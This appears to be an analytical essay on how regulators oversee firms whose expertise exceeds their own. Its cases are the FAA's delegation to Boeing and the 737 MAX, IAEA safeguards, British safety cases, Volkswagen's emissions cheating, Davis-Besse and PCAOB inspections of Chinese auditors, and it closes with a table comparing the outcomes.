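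The birds must hit the engine at its most vulnerable point. On most modern engines that is the leading edge of the fan blade, but a heavier or faster bird can shift the greatest stress elsewhere, such as the blade's root. Engineers also dispute the speed. Testers fire the bird at 200 knots, roughly takeoff or landing speed, and critics want 250 knots, the legal maximum below 10,000 feet. The FAA answers that a faster bird would make the test easier, because at 200 knots the blade slices off the largest piece of bird at the worst angle. The pilots' union doubted that anyone had proved this. Such questions, about a single test of one part of the aircraft, involve materials scientists, statisticians and ornithologists, who rely partly on best guesses.

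Reliability is even harder to test. A common requirement for a critical component is an average of a billion hours before it fails. Downer (2017) points out in *The Aviation Paradox* that a single test unit would have to run for more than 114,000 years to demonstrate that. Engineers instead install two units and multiply their probabilities of failure. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given period, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million, provided that the failures are independent. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both units, the chance is about 1 in a million, a hundred times higher. No practical test can show which figure is right, so the regulator has to accept somebody's judgment that the units are independent.

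Yet airliners are about as reliable as the calculations predict. Downer attributes this to manufacturers changing their designs slowly and learning from long experience in service, so that most of a new model has already been proven in older ones. Reactors are too few and too varied for manufacturers to learn this way, and nobody can check their predicted reliability against the record, even long after they start running.

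### Engineers who answer to two employers

In Downer's view, the FAA would be badly placed to make these judgments even with unlimited money, because they depend on knowledge that engineers pick up only by working closely on a particular system. The agency therefore relies on delegation, letting the firm's own staff carry out checks on its behalf. Congress first authorized the practice in the 1920s. In the system Downer describes, the FAA appointed designees, usually company engineers with 15 to 20 years' experience. The manufacturer nominated and paid them, and the FAA chose, trained and supervised them. They oversaw tests and checked calculations for aircraft they were helping to build.

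Officially, the designees did the routine work and the FAA kept the important decisions, such as how to design the tests. That division broke down as aircraft became more complex. In 1989 an internal review found that the FAA had delegated almost all the certification work on the 747-400's flight management system because its own staff did not know the system well enough to contribute.

Between 1980 and 1992, the number of designees under the FAA's two main certification branches rose by 330 percent, while FAA certification staff grew by 31 percent. The ratio went from about 3 designees per staff member to 11, and it passed 30 in some sections that dealt with the most complex systems. In 1993 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the FAA was delegating 90 to 95 percent of its regulatory activities.

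Downer calls the work that remains "second-order" regulation. Officials who cannot judge a flight computer can still find out which engineers are competent and honest. They talk with the manufacturer's staff throughout the design process and hear the gossip about which teams are struggling. Downer thinks the FAA would probably notice if people who mattered had serious doubts about a design. Regulators elsewhere work similarly. One at Britain's Ministry of Defence described organizations in which some groups were fit for safety-critical work and others could not be trusted with a slot machine. An oil regulator asked contractors not to replace key people without consulting the regulator first.

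Designees have a conflict of interest because they are paid by the manufacturer whose problems they are supposed to report to the FAA. Official reviews have largely dismissed this concern, reasoning that crashes hurt business so much that manufacturers share the FAA's interest in safety. The history of the DC-10 supports this argument. After a string of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled their options to buy it, few bought its successor, and its maker, McDonnell Douglas, eventually had to merge with Boeing.

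Downer finds the argument from self-interest credible but incomplete. A manufacturer may stake the company on a new model, and a failed certification can be enormously expensive, so it has reasons to tolerate some risk. Engineers are also unlikely to be the most impartial judges of systems they helped build. And if self-interest were enough to keep aircraft safe, the FAA would be unnecessary. Downer still considers these objections largely moot, because any other arrangement would depend on the same engineers.

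Depending on insiders has other drawbacks. The FAA and the industry define a safe aircraft as one that does not crash, which makes it hard to argue for smoke hoods or backward-facing seats, even though about 80 percent of American airline accidents are survivable. The FAA also presents certification to the public as objective measurement and seldom mentions designees. Downer objects that this keeps citizens from discussing how far the interests of manufacturers and regulators coincide, a question they are able to discuss.

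### The 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019 two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing all 346 people on board. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, explains how false readings from one sensor on each flight led new software, called MCAS, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two of these sensors, which measure the angle at which it meets the air, but MCAS relied on only one. The software pushed the nose down more than twenty times on the first flight and four times on the second, and the pilots lost control.

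By then the FAA had gone beyond individual designees and delegated authority to a unit inside Boeing, whose staff Boeing chose. Gates (2021) reported in *The Seattle Times* that 47 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf, or about 32 each. An official who did nothing else all year would have had only about 60 hours per employee to learn whose judgment to trust.

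For the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), technical staff from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities examined the plane's certification. Shepardson and Freed (2019), in *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*, quote their finding that the documents submitted to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as one complete function. According to AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel thought the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposals properly. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot training group about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only pilot charged.

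Boeing also hid that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80 percent of the aircraft. The committee's leaders, DeFazio and Larsen, wrote to the Transportation Department's inspector general that Boeing had kept building aircraft with the faulty alert and had concealed the fault from the FAA, airlines and pilots for more than a year.

The inquiries disagreed about how much to blame delegation itself. The House staff attributed the FAA's failures to regulatory capture. The international panel held that the FAA had left too many decisions to Boeing without proper oversight, but also that, with adequate FAA engagement, "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety", as quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General reported in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established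 process, but that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure that its members were independent enough.

Downer had written that an aircraft could pass every test and still be unsafe, and an aircraft that crashed twice after going through the approved process fits that argument well. The FAA's informal knowledge of Boeing was less useful than Downer expected. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had perceived possible undue pressure. An FAA expert panel later reviewed Boeing's safety culture on Congress's orders and conducted more than 250 interviews. It reported in 2024 that employees, including members of the delegated unit, questioned whether they could report safety problems without retaliation. Gossip is useful to a regulator only if people are willing to talk, and a company can discourage them from talking without lying to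 the FAA.

### A limit on production

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused doorway blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. Downer's argument concerns new designs and does little to excuse the FAA here, because noticing a missing bolt doesn't require years of experience with flight software. DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) called the agency's processes ineffective.

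The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day. On January 24 the FAA (2024) announced that it would not let Boeing expand MAX production or add production lines for the aircraft until it was satisfied that Boeing had resolved its quality problems. That held Boeing to 38 aircraft a month. Because Boeing had a long queue of customers, the limit delayed a good deal of income. The FAA could enforce it by counting aircraft. Boeing had to show that its factories had improved before it could build more, and in the model of targeted scrutiny, a release rule of this kind let an agency manage with weaker inspections.

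The FAA also strengthened its inspections. The agency's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) records a six-week audit that found violations in how Boeing controlled its manufacturing process, parts and finished products. The FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for correcting them, put more inspectors in the factories, and met the company's leaders every week. No one can separate the effect of the cap from the effect of these measures. Fortune (2025) reported that output in 2024 fell well below the cap, so for part of that time the cap restricted Boeing's plans but not its actual production.

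In October 2025, after inspectors reviewed the production lines, the FAA allowed Boeing to build 42 737 Max aircraft a month. In May 2026, after another review, it supported an increase to 47. AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* describes the cap as lifted in 2025, while The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* described output as still capped at 42 in May 2026. Either way, Boeing has made each increase only after an FAA review. In late November, Johnsson and Ostrower's (2026) *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* reported that Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before a new fourth line in Everett, Washington, could start deliveries.

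The FAA is no longer what limits Boeing's production rate. According to HeadTopics' *Boeing Targets 47 Monthly 737s by Early 2027*, the company was still building about 42 a month in November 2026 and had postponed the move to 47 that it had planned for that summer. Boeing says it has halved out-of-sequence work, which contributed to the door-plug accident. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, has said the main factory cannot reach 57 a month, a rate the company once hoped for, under its present safety and quality processes. The change in Boeing's plans is better evidence than the statements about safety culture, because it costs the company money.

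The FAA has meanwhile returned some of the work it took back. It had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, the final approval for each finished aircraft, for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued them in alternate weeks (FAA 2025). In July 2026 the FAA gave the whole job back to Boeing, saying that quality findings had been comparable whichever of them issued the certificates (FAA 2026). This resembles the comparison in Gujarat between audit firms' reports under two sets of rules, but it is a weaker test because Boeing knew whose week it was and the announcement gives no figures.

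### From counting to judging

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Its basic method, according to Nuclear Engineering International, is material accountancy. A country declares its nuclear material, inspectors measure it independently, and seals and cameras help them keep track of it between visits. If the figures do not match, the country has to explain the difference.

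This works only for material that a country declares. In the early 1990s international inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons program, and the IAEA began to look beyond the accounts. Anna Weichselbraun, an anthropologist who did fieldwork in the section that trains the agency's inspectors, describes the change in *From Accountants to Detectives* (2020). Most of the inspectors were used to reasoning from measurements, as engineers do, and now they had to judge whether a whole country might be working toward a bomb.

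Weichselbraun explains in an interview with Ballesteros that the IAEA set the standard by choosing plausible routes to a weapon instead of considering every possible one. Inspectors complained that even this took too long for countries with large nuclear industries, and some suggested leaving it to a computer. The agency's guide therefore also covers how long each route would take, so that inspectors can examine the quickest first. A plausible route is one that a sensible engineer would choose, but some countries have cheated with methods that the IAEA had dismissed as outdated. Iraq, for example, enriched uranium with electromagnetic separators, which the United States had given up in the 1940s.

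IAEA inspectors accept that they can never rule out a secret program. Weichselbraun found that the diplomats who represent member states are less comfortable with this. Weichselbraun's earlier dissertation reports that member states have been deeply suspicious of the analysts who gather information on a country's science and industry, because their work resembles that of a national intelligence service. A government can more easily dismiss an analyst's judgment as biased than a measurement from a scale. The IAEA has no enforcement powers, so its conclusions matter only if they persuade governments that have them.

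Inspectors at nuclear power plants have much better access, although Feinstein's statistical study found that they differ considerably in how much they notice. In Belgium, inspectors from Bel V, a technical body that supports the nuclear regulator, try to use their impressions systematically. After a contact with a plant, they fill in an observation sheet with what they saw, such as how managers talk about safety or whether workers follow procedures. Each year they assess the sheets together and discuss the result with the company. At one plant they concluded that people trusted the formal procedures so much that they paid little attention to human error and treated it as unmanageable, an attitude the inspectors called fatalism.

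A few weeks later the plant's head of safety explained the problem of fatalism at length to a visiting inspector, before realizing that this inspector had diagnosed it. Bel V took this as a sign that the plant had accepted the criticism. It may equally show that the manager had learned which words the regulator liked. The plant's own incident analyses would be a better guide, since inspectors can check whether they have begun to deal with human error.

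### Making the firm argue its own safety

British regulators put more of the burden on the company by requiring a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Nuclear site licenses require operators to have one. Britain extended the requirement to offshore oil on the recommendation of Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha platform fire, which killed 167 people.

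The company starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until each rests on evidence. A claim that a reactor will always shut down safely might depend on having two shutdown systems, each of which fails no more than once in a thousand demands. Test records can support that figure. Multiplying the two rates gives one failure in a million demands, but only if no single fault can disable both systems, which the company has to argue from the design. The regulator's specialists then look for gaps in the argument. They may question the test records or think of a fault that would disable both systems. The regulator can withhold permission because of a gap, without having to show that the reactor is dangerous.

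In 2009 the British nuclear regulator objected to the design of the European Pressurised Reactor, which the French companies EDF and Areva hoped to build in Britain. Its specialists said the computers that ran the reactor from day to day were not independent enough of the ones that would protect it in an emergency. The French and Finnish regulators joined them in a public statement, and the companies changed the design and added a backup system that did not use computers. The regulators did not need to find a fault in the software to get these changes.

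Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared and approved it had already assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for 30 years, and nobody had challenged the safety case's argument.

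Safety cases still require expertise, because a regulator who could not understand the Nimrod's fuel system would not have spotted the errors either. But that expertise may be easier to gain. Downer borrows a distinction from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans between experts who can contribute to a technical field and people who know it well enough to discuss it with those experts. An official in the second group could not design a reactor's control system, but could ask its designers why one fault would not disable both computers and judge whether they had answered the question.

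### How much of the gap can regulators close?

Downer's claim that even infinite resources would leave the FAA unable to judge aircraft for itself is hard to test, because the FAA has never had close to unlimited resources. Some of Downer's own evidence points to neglect. The agency identified 23 technical fields in which it needed its own specialist, got permission to hire 11 and filled 8 posts. In 2004, auditors examined the training records of 90 certification engineers and found that 43 percent had received little or no technical training that directly supported certification. Many had taken management courses instead. After the MAX crashes, Insurance Journal (2021) reported that the FAA had lacked the expertise and manpower to oversee Boeing's delegated staff adequately, and that Congress had passed a law to strengthen the agency's staffing.

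Whether more staff would help depends on what the regulator is missing. Hiring would not settle the argument over how fast to fire a bird, because specialists outside the FAA disagree about it too. More staff might have helped with MCAS, though. The inspector general found that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, which suggests that it could have understood them earlier. An engineer who knew that the software could push the nose down repeatedly and relied on one sensor would hardly have needed years at Boeing to ask what would happen if the sensor failed.

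The importance of MCAS is easier to see in hindsight. In 2016, nothing singled it out among the airliner's many systems. A larger FAA staff could have examined more of them but would still have depended partly on Boeing to point out what was new. That dependence is why concealment did so much damage, and why penalties for misleading a regulator matter even when the regulator has plenty of engineers.

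Even when a regulator runs its own tests and measures the right thing, the firm may be able to affect the results. When the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again, it used a simulator to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests.

The IAEA's experience with laboratories is more encouraging. Its inspectors wipe surfaces to collect dust and send the samples to the agency's own laboratories. According to Georgia Tech, a particle smaller than a speck of dust is enough for these laboratories to determine how far uranium has been enriched, although the analysis takes days or weeks. In 1992, such analysis indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, not just once as it had said. The laboratories could not tell how much plutonium was missing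 from the declaration, so the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA had detected the false statement without North Korea's help but could not investigate further without access.

Patrick Roberts, a researcher at Virginia Tech, studied the IAEA for nearly two years for NPEC, a nonproliferation group in Washington, and concluded that in many cases the agency may not be able to detect diversion even with proper access. Roberts nevertheless recommended, among other things, giving it more authority to inspect. Dust sampling also depends on enrichment leaving physical traces that are hard to clean up. A change to flight software leaves its traces in the company's files, so a laboratory is of little use to a regulator who has not seen them.

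The FAA has since shown that it can take back work it had delegated. The 2020 law gave it a say over who serves in Boeing's unit. When it certified the MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft, in August 2026, the FAA (2026) stated that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, pilot alerts and other new or critical features. The larger MAX 10 followed in October, and Military Aerospace's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026) calls it the first commercial model certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law, which include better documentation of safety assessments. But the MAX-7 took almost a decade to approve, and it was a variant of an aircraft the FAA already knew well, with two crashes having shown which systems to examine.

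## Three cases: Volkswagen, Davis-Besse and Chinese audit firms

The FAA learned what it had missed in the 737 MAX only after two crashes. American regulators got an earlier warning about high emissions from Volkswagen's diesel cars, through a university study, but they spent another sixteen months asking questions, running tests and making threats before the company admitted the cause.

### Volkswagen's 2.0-liter engines

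A carmaker needs an EPA certificate for each model year before it can sell a car in the United States, and it also needs approval from the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to sell the car in California. The application includes results from a laboratory test that runs the car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. The carmaker must also list and justify every feature that changes how the emission controls work. A feature that weakens the controls in normal driving without a permitted reason is a "defeat device", and the EPA does not certify cars that have one.

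Volkswagen exploited the published sequence of the official emissions test. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and accepted as true the statement of facts in the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. Its engineers could not build a diesel that both met the American limits and appealed to buyers, so they wrote software that recognized the test. The cars ran cleanly in the laboratory but emitted up to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. When some engineers objected in 2006, a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. The probability of detection was close to zero, and repeating the official test on every car Volkswagen sold would not have raised it.

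Researchers at West Virginia University got around the software by measuring exhaust on the road, in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit group. Two of the three cars they tested were Volkswagens, which emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen employees learned the results in March 2014. At a U.S. House hearing in October 2015, a congressman put the cost of the study at $50,000 to $70,000. Christopher Grundler, whose EPA office oversaw vehicle emissions with about 340 staff and $100 million a year, did not blame the budget for his office's failure to detect the cheating.

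On April 28, 2014, a Volkswagen task force briefed a senior supervisor on the study and on the fines the company could face. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Hearing on “Volkswagen’s Emissions Cheating Allegations”* (2015) gives the maximum as $37,500 for each car sold without a valid certificate, or about $18 billion for the roughly 482,000 cars in the EPA's first notice. Supervisors, including the one who was briefed, decided to conceal the software while appearing to cooperate. The size of the potential penalty gave them a strong reason to avoid detection, as it does for the polluters in Heyes's model.

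CARB led the questioning, and its questions became more specific. Grundler testified that Volkswagen gave several plausible explanations, some chemical and some physical. On October 1, 2014, its employees blamed driving patterns and technical faults. On December 2 they proposed new software, and that month the company began a voluntary recall of about 500,000 cars. CARB let the recall proceed but said it would test the result.

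Meanwhile, Volkswagen was using a software update to improve the cheating. Around 2014 it told regulators and customers that the update would make the cars better. The update also helped the cars recognize a test by the angle of the steering wheel, which stays still when a car is tested on rollers. An agency that only counted updated cars would have recorded the update as progress.

CARB began testing repaired cars on May 6, 2015, in the laboratory and on the road, and found that the recall had achieved little. It gave Volkswagen and the EPA the results on July 8. The regulators then threatened not to certify the company's 2016 diesels. The House committee's staff dated the refusal to August, but Volkswagen's supervisors knew of the threat by July 27, when they received a briefing they had requested because of it.

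On August 5 two employees met a CARB official in Michigan and still did not mention the software. On August 18 supervisors, hoping to get the 2016 cars approved, signed off on a script for continuing the concealment at a meeting in California the next day. At the meeting, an employee disobeyed instructions and told CARB that some of the cars treated their emissions differently on rollers and on the road. On September 3 a supervisor formally admitted to the defeat device, but gave the false impression of having only just learned about it. Around this time about 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered.

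### What ended the denial

Associated Press' *VW executive* (2015) reported that Volkswagen confessed only when regulators refused to approve the 2016 cars. California's regulator, CARB, gives more credit to its own engineers. According to its *California to Receive $153M in Final Settlement with Volkswagen*, CARB technicians realized they were not getting the full story and began running specially designed test cycles, and Volkswagen, unable to explain the results, finally admitted it was cheating. CARB has an obvious interest in this version, but the dates give it some support.

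On January 27, 2015, CARB told Volkswagen that it would not approve the 2016 models with the larger 3.0-liter engine, which Audi built, until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. This was close to an experiment, because CARB had the same leverage over Audi that it would have over Volkswagen that summer, but no troubling test results for these engines. On March 24, Audi's staff told CARB that the engines were fine, although they contained a defeat device. CARB approved the cars the next day.

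Withholding approval produced a false answer in eight weeks. Road measurements alone also failed. Through 2014 the regulators had striking results for the 2.0-liter engines but were not yet blocking any sales, and Volkswagen held them off with explanations and a recall. The company confessed only when the next year's cars could not go on sale and CARB could show that the recall had not worked.

The withheld certificate explains why Volkswagen had to keep talking to CARB, but not why it told the truth, since its supervisors responded to the threat by approving another script. CARB's tests had made that script hard to believe by showing that the repairs based on each earlier innocent explanation had failed. Such testing was probably rarer than the power to withhold a certificate, which any agency that certifies cars has. Few agencies would have spent the spring retesting cars after a voluntary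 recall.

One employee's decision also mattered, because the supervisors might otherwise have held out for longer. The statement of facts does not give the reason for the decision, which could have been mainly the blocked sales, the test results or a bad conscience.

### The second round

Grundler told Congress that the EPA would be "unpredictable" in its testing. On September 25, 2015, the EPA and CARB both warned manufacturers that they would screen cars for defeat devices with new tests, which software written to recognize a published test sequence would not detect.

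In a letter of November 2, *Defeat Device Screening Volkswagen Group of America, Inc. (VW)* (2015), CARB told the company that two of its 3.0-liter cars, an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg, behaved like the cars in which it had already admitted cheating. Tests by the EPA and the Canadian environment ministry had similar results. CARB gave Volkswagen 72 hours to respond. As an incentive, it said that when deciding on enforcement it would take into account any information that reduced the work of further testing, which was expensive.

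Volkswagen issued a denial the same day. On November 19, seventeen days later, Audi's representatives admitted that the 3.0-liter engines contained three undisclosed features and, when the EPA pressed them, that one of these was a defeat device. They also admitted more than the agencies had evidence for. The EPA's notice covered certain cars from 2014 to 2016, but according to EPA's *All 3.0-Liter Diesel Engine Vehicles Affected* (2015), the representatives said the problem extended to all the 3.0-liter engines back to 2009.

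Even this admission was incomplete. In May 2016 Audi revealed additional elements within two of the features, and in July it conceded that parts of those two also met the definition of a defeat device. Pressure backed by tests brought out the facts much faster the second time, but still in stages, so the regulators would have been wrong to treat the first confession as complete.

### Davis-Besse

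Davis-Besse is a nuclear power station in Ohio. Its reactor lid was a dome of carbon steel more than six inches thick, with nozzles running through it for the rods that control the reaction. The cooling water contains boric acid, which can eat through carbon steel if it leaks. In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around similar nozzles. A large enough crack of this kind could cause a nozzle to break off.

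That August, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked operators of similar reactors how they had inspected their nozzles and what they planned to do. It wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect them by December 31. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, wanted to wait until a refueling shutdown at the end of March 2002.

The NRC's staff could not inspect the nozzles while the reactor was running. They had to rely on FirstEnergy's account of its earlier inspections, in which workers had looked under the insulation with a camera through small openings. But the agency could threaten to close the plant, and according to *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a report by critics of the NRC, its staff had prepared an order to shut it by December 31.

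The staff never issued the order. FirstEnergy argued that its past inspections showed the lid was in good condition. It also offered to run the reactor at a lower temperature, which slows cracking. The staff decided they had enough information to let the plant run until February 16, 2002, about halfway between the two dates.

The reactor shut down on that day, and inspectors working for the operator found cracked nozzles. On March 5, workers repairing one of them found a cavity in the lid. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* gives its area as 20 to 30 square inches. The acid had gone through all 6.63 inches of the steel and left only a thin stainless-steel lining, which was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure but had been holding it.

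Some of what FirstEnergy had told the NRC was untrue. Boric acid deposits had kept its workers from seeing many of the nozzles in the earlier inspections. In a 2006 agreement with the Justice Department, the company accepted that employees had knowingly misled the agency and paid $28 million. Juries later convicted two former employees.

According to the trade magazine ENR, the NRC's inspector general, its internal investigator, reported in December 2002 that the staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. The inspector general also thought the agency had in effect begun to require proof that a plant was dangerous before closing it. The NRC's chairman replied for all five commissioners in *Report on NRC’s Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003). He accepted one of the inspector general's five findings as partly correct and called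 the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

The staff's motives remain in dispute, but the agency's own reviews criticize its handling of what it knew. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (September 2002) concluded that the agency had failed to put together information about the plant that it already had or could have obtained. Some of that information dated from a refueling shutdown in April 2000. Bell's *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (2004) cites an NRC management memorandum that called the agency's work during that shutdown an institutional failure. The OIG inquiry was about leaking boric acid and corrosion. An official who connected those leaks with the cracks at Oconee would have had good reason to doubt FirstEnergy's assurances in 2001.

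Congress's auditors were harsher. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) argued that the NRC should have found or prevented the corrosion, and that its process for deciding on the delay was not credible. GAO also held that the NRC's own risk estimate exceeded the level the NRC normally accepts, which the NRC denied. Either way, the estimate could not have been much use, because the staff were calculating the risk from cracked nozzles and did not know about the hole.

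An earlier shutdown might not have prevented much of the damage. In its reply to the GAO, the NRC (2004) quoted its task force's view that the missing information might have led it to the leaks and corrosion only "a few months sooner". If the acid had been corroding the metal for years, as FirstEnergy first concluded, inspectors on December 31 would have found almost the same cavity, and the plant would have run for about six and a half fewer weeks. In 2007 the NRC learned that a consultant for FirstEnergy had concluded that the cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks, in which case a December shutdown could have prevented most of the damage. But FirstEnergy had commissioned the analysis for a dispute with its insurer, where a sudden accident would presumably have helped it more than years of neglect, so the longer estimate seems more reliable. The shutdown order would have been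 worth issuing on either estimate.

Volkswagen needed a new certificate every year, so CARB and the EPA could stop the 2016 diesels by not acting. Davis-Besse already had its license, so the NRC had to act to stop it. This difference had little to do with the regulators' expertise. Volkswagen lost sales with every week of further discussion, while FirstEnergy could go on selling electricity. A regulator's threat is much weaker if the firm can keep operating while it negotiates.

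### Chinese audit firms

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires any firm that audits a company listed in the United States to register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and submit to its inspections. Inspectors choose some of the firm's audits and read the work papers, which record what the auditors checked and what evidence they found. For years the Chinese authorities openly refused to allow these inspections in mainland China, or of Hong Kong firms' mainland business, citing national sovereignty and state secrets. The board could read a Chinese company's published accounts and see the auditor's signature on them, but it could not read the work papers.

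In an early attempt to put pressure on the audit firms, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a case in December 2012 against the Chinese affiliates of the largest international accounting firms for refusing to hand over work papers. A judge at the agency ruled in January 2014 that they should lose the right to audit American-listed companies for six months. In February 2015 four of them settled for $500,000 each and continued auditing. The firms could not easily obey, because they risked punishment under Chinese law for handing over the papers. A full ban would also have left many listed companies without an auditor, so it was hard to believe that the SEC would impose one.

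In January 2020, an anonymous report circulated by short sellers accused the Chinese chain Luckin Coffee of inventing sales. That April, Luckin disclosed that staff had fabricated about $300 million in sales. The scandal helped the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act pass Congress, and it became law in December 2020. The Act requires the SEC to ban trading in the shares of companies that rely on auditors in a foreign jurisdiction if the PCAOB determines for three years in a row that an authority there is preventing it from inspecting or investigating those auditors completely.

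The new threat fell on the companies and, through them, on the Chinese government, which could change the policy. The law also set a timetable for a ban and required the SEC to impose it, so the SEC no longer had to decide whether a ban was worth the disruption. In December 2021 the PCAOB made its first determinations, for mainland China and Hong Kong. By the following summer the SEC had named more than 150 companies, including the online retailer Alibaba.

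On August 26, 2022, the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. According to the American account, the board would choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese side, and its inspectors would see complete, unredacted work papers and could interview any of the staff involved. The Chinese regulator emphasized instead that the Americans would obtain documents through Chinese officials, who would also take part in interviews. The board did not have to settle beforehand which account was right, because it would find out within weeks.

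More than 30 inspectors worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks that autumn. They examined eight audits, four by KPMG's mainland firm and four by PwC's Hong Kong firm. On December 15 the board announced that it had gained complete access and withdrew its determinations, which stopped the countdown to a trading ban.

In reports published in May 2023, the inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG audits and three of the four by PwC. Such a deficiency means that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the company's accounts may still be correct. Worldwide, the board found such deficiencies in about 40 percent of the audits it inspected in 2022. Eight audits are too few for a precise rate, and inspectors choose risky ones. The board also said that poor results are common the first time it inspects in a country. But these firms had been signing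 audits for American investors for years, and nobody outside China had been able to tell how much evidence they gathered.

Further inspections led to penalties. In November 2023 the board fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms $7 million in total because employees had shared answers to tests in their compulsory training.

The threat is still in the law, and it has become tougher. In December 2022 Congress cut the period before a trading ban from three years to two. The board can also make a new determination as soon as the Chinese authorities obstruct it, without waiting for a yearly review, though it had not done so by mid-2025. That year Congress considered abolishing the board and moving its work to the SEC, which would have left it unclear whether China still had to honor its agreement with the board, but the Senate dropped the provision. American politicians have also talked about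 delisting Chinese companies as part of a wider trade dispute. That could weaken the original threat, because China gains less by opening its audit files if its companies may be delisted anyway.

On August 12, 2022, two weeks before the agreement was signed, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited the cost of the listing and low trading volume. It is at least as likely that the Chinese government did not want foreigners reading files on its energy and insurance companies. A threat to exclude firms from a market can make those with the most sensitive records leave, and the overseer then learns nothing about them.

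### Comparing the cases

Volkswagen's denial went through stages that involved different tests and threats, so comparing the stages is more useful than treating the whole affair as one success. The table compares them on three conditions: whether the overseer had a sign of trouble that did not come from the firm, whether refusing or delaying harmed the firm, and whether the overseer could recognize a bad answer.

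| Episode | Independent signal | Cost of holding out | Ability to recognize a bad answer | What the overseer got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen 2.0-liter, 2014 | Road tests by a university | Low until someone proved a violation | Weak | False explanations and a recall that did little |
| Volkswagen 3.0-liter, January to March 2015 | None for these engines | High, no approval for 2016 models | Weak | A false assurance |
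| Volkswagen 2.0-liter, July to September 2015 | CARB's tests of repaired cars | High, no approval for 2016 models | Strong | An admission |
| Volkswagen 3.0-liter, November 2015 | New screening tests | High, after the first scandal | Strong | An admission in 17 days, later extended |
| Davis-Besse, autumn 2001 | Cracks at another plant, past leaks at this one | Low once the staff dropped the order | Weak, though the agency had relevant records | False assurances and a later date |
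| Chinese audit firms, 2020 to 2022 | Luckin's fraud, years of open refusal | High, on a fixed timetable | Strong, since inspectors either saw complete files or did not | Access to the files |

In every row with a good outcome, the overseer had all three conditions. This pattern is weak evidence, because six episodes are too few to separate the effects of three conditions that tend to occur together. An agency that has its own test results can usually recognize a bad answer as well, and can more easily justify a severe threat to a court or a legislature. The comparison between Audi's engines in March and Volkswagen's in the summer is the most informative, because the firm, the regulator and the threat were almost the same while the test results differed.

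Davis-Besse suggests that recognizing a bad answer takes more than equipment. The NRC's nuclear expertise far exceeded CARB's access to Volkswagen's software, but CARB tested Volkswagen's explanation, while the NRC's staff treated FirstEnergy's as grounds for a compromise. The NRC's staff could have demanded the recordings of past inspections and counted the visible nozzles, which would have been much less work than opening up the reactor.

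The PCAOB demanded access, whereas CARB and the NRC demanded information, which a firm can falsify. PCAOB inspectors knew on the first morning whether a file was missing pages. Once they had access, they no longer needed the threat to make the auditors truthful, although they still needed it to keep the files open. An overseer with a strong threat and little ability to judge explanations therefore seems to do better by using the threat to get access.

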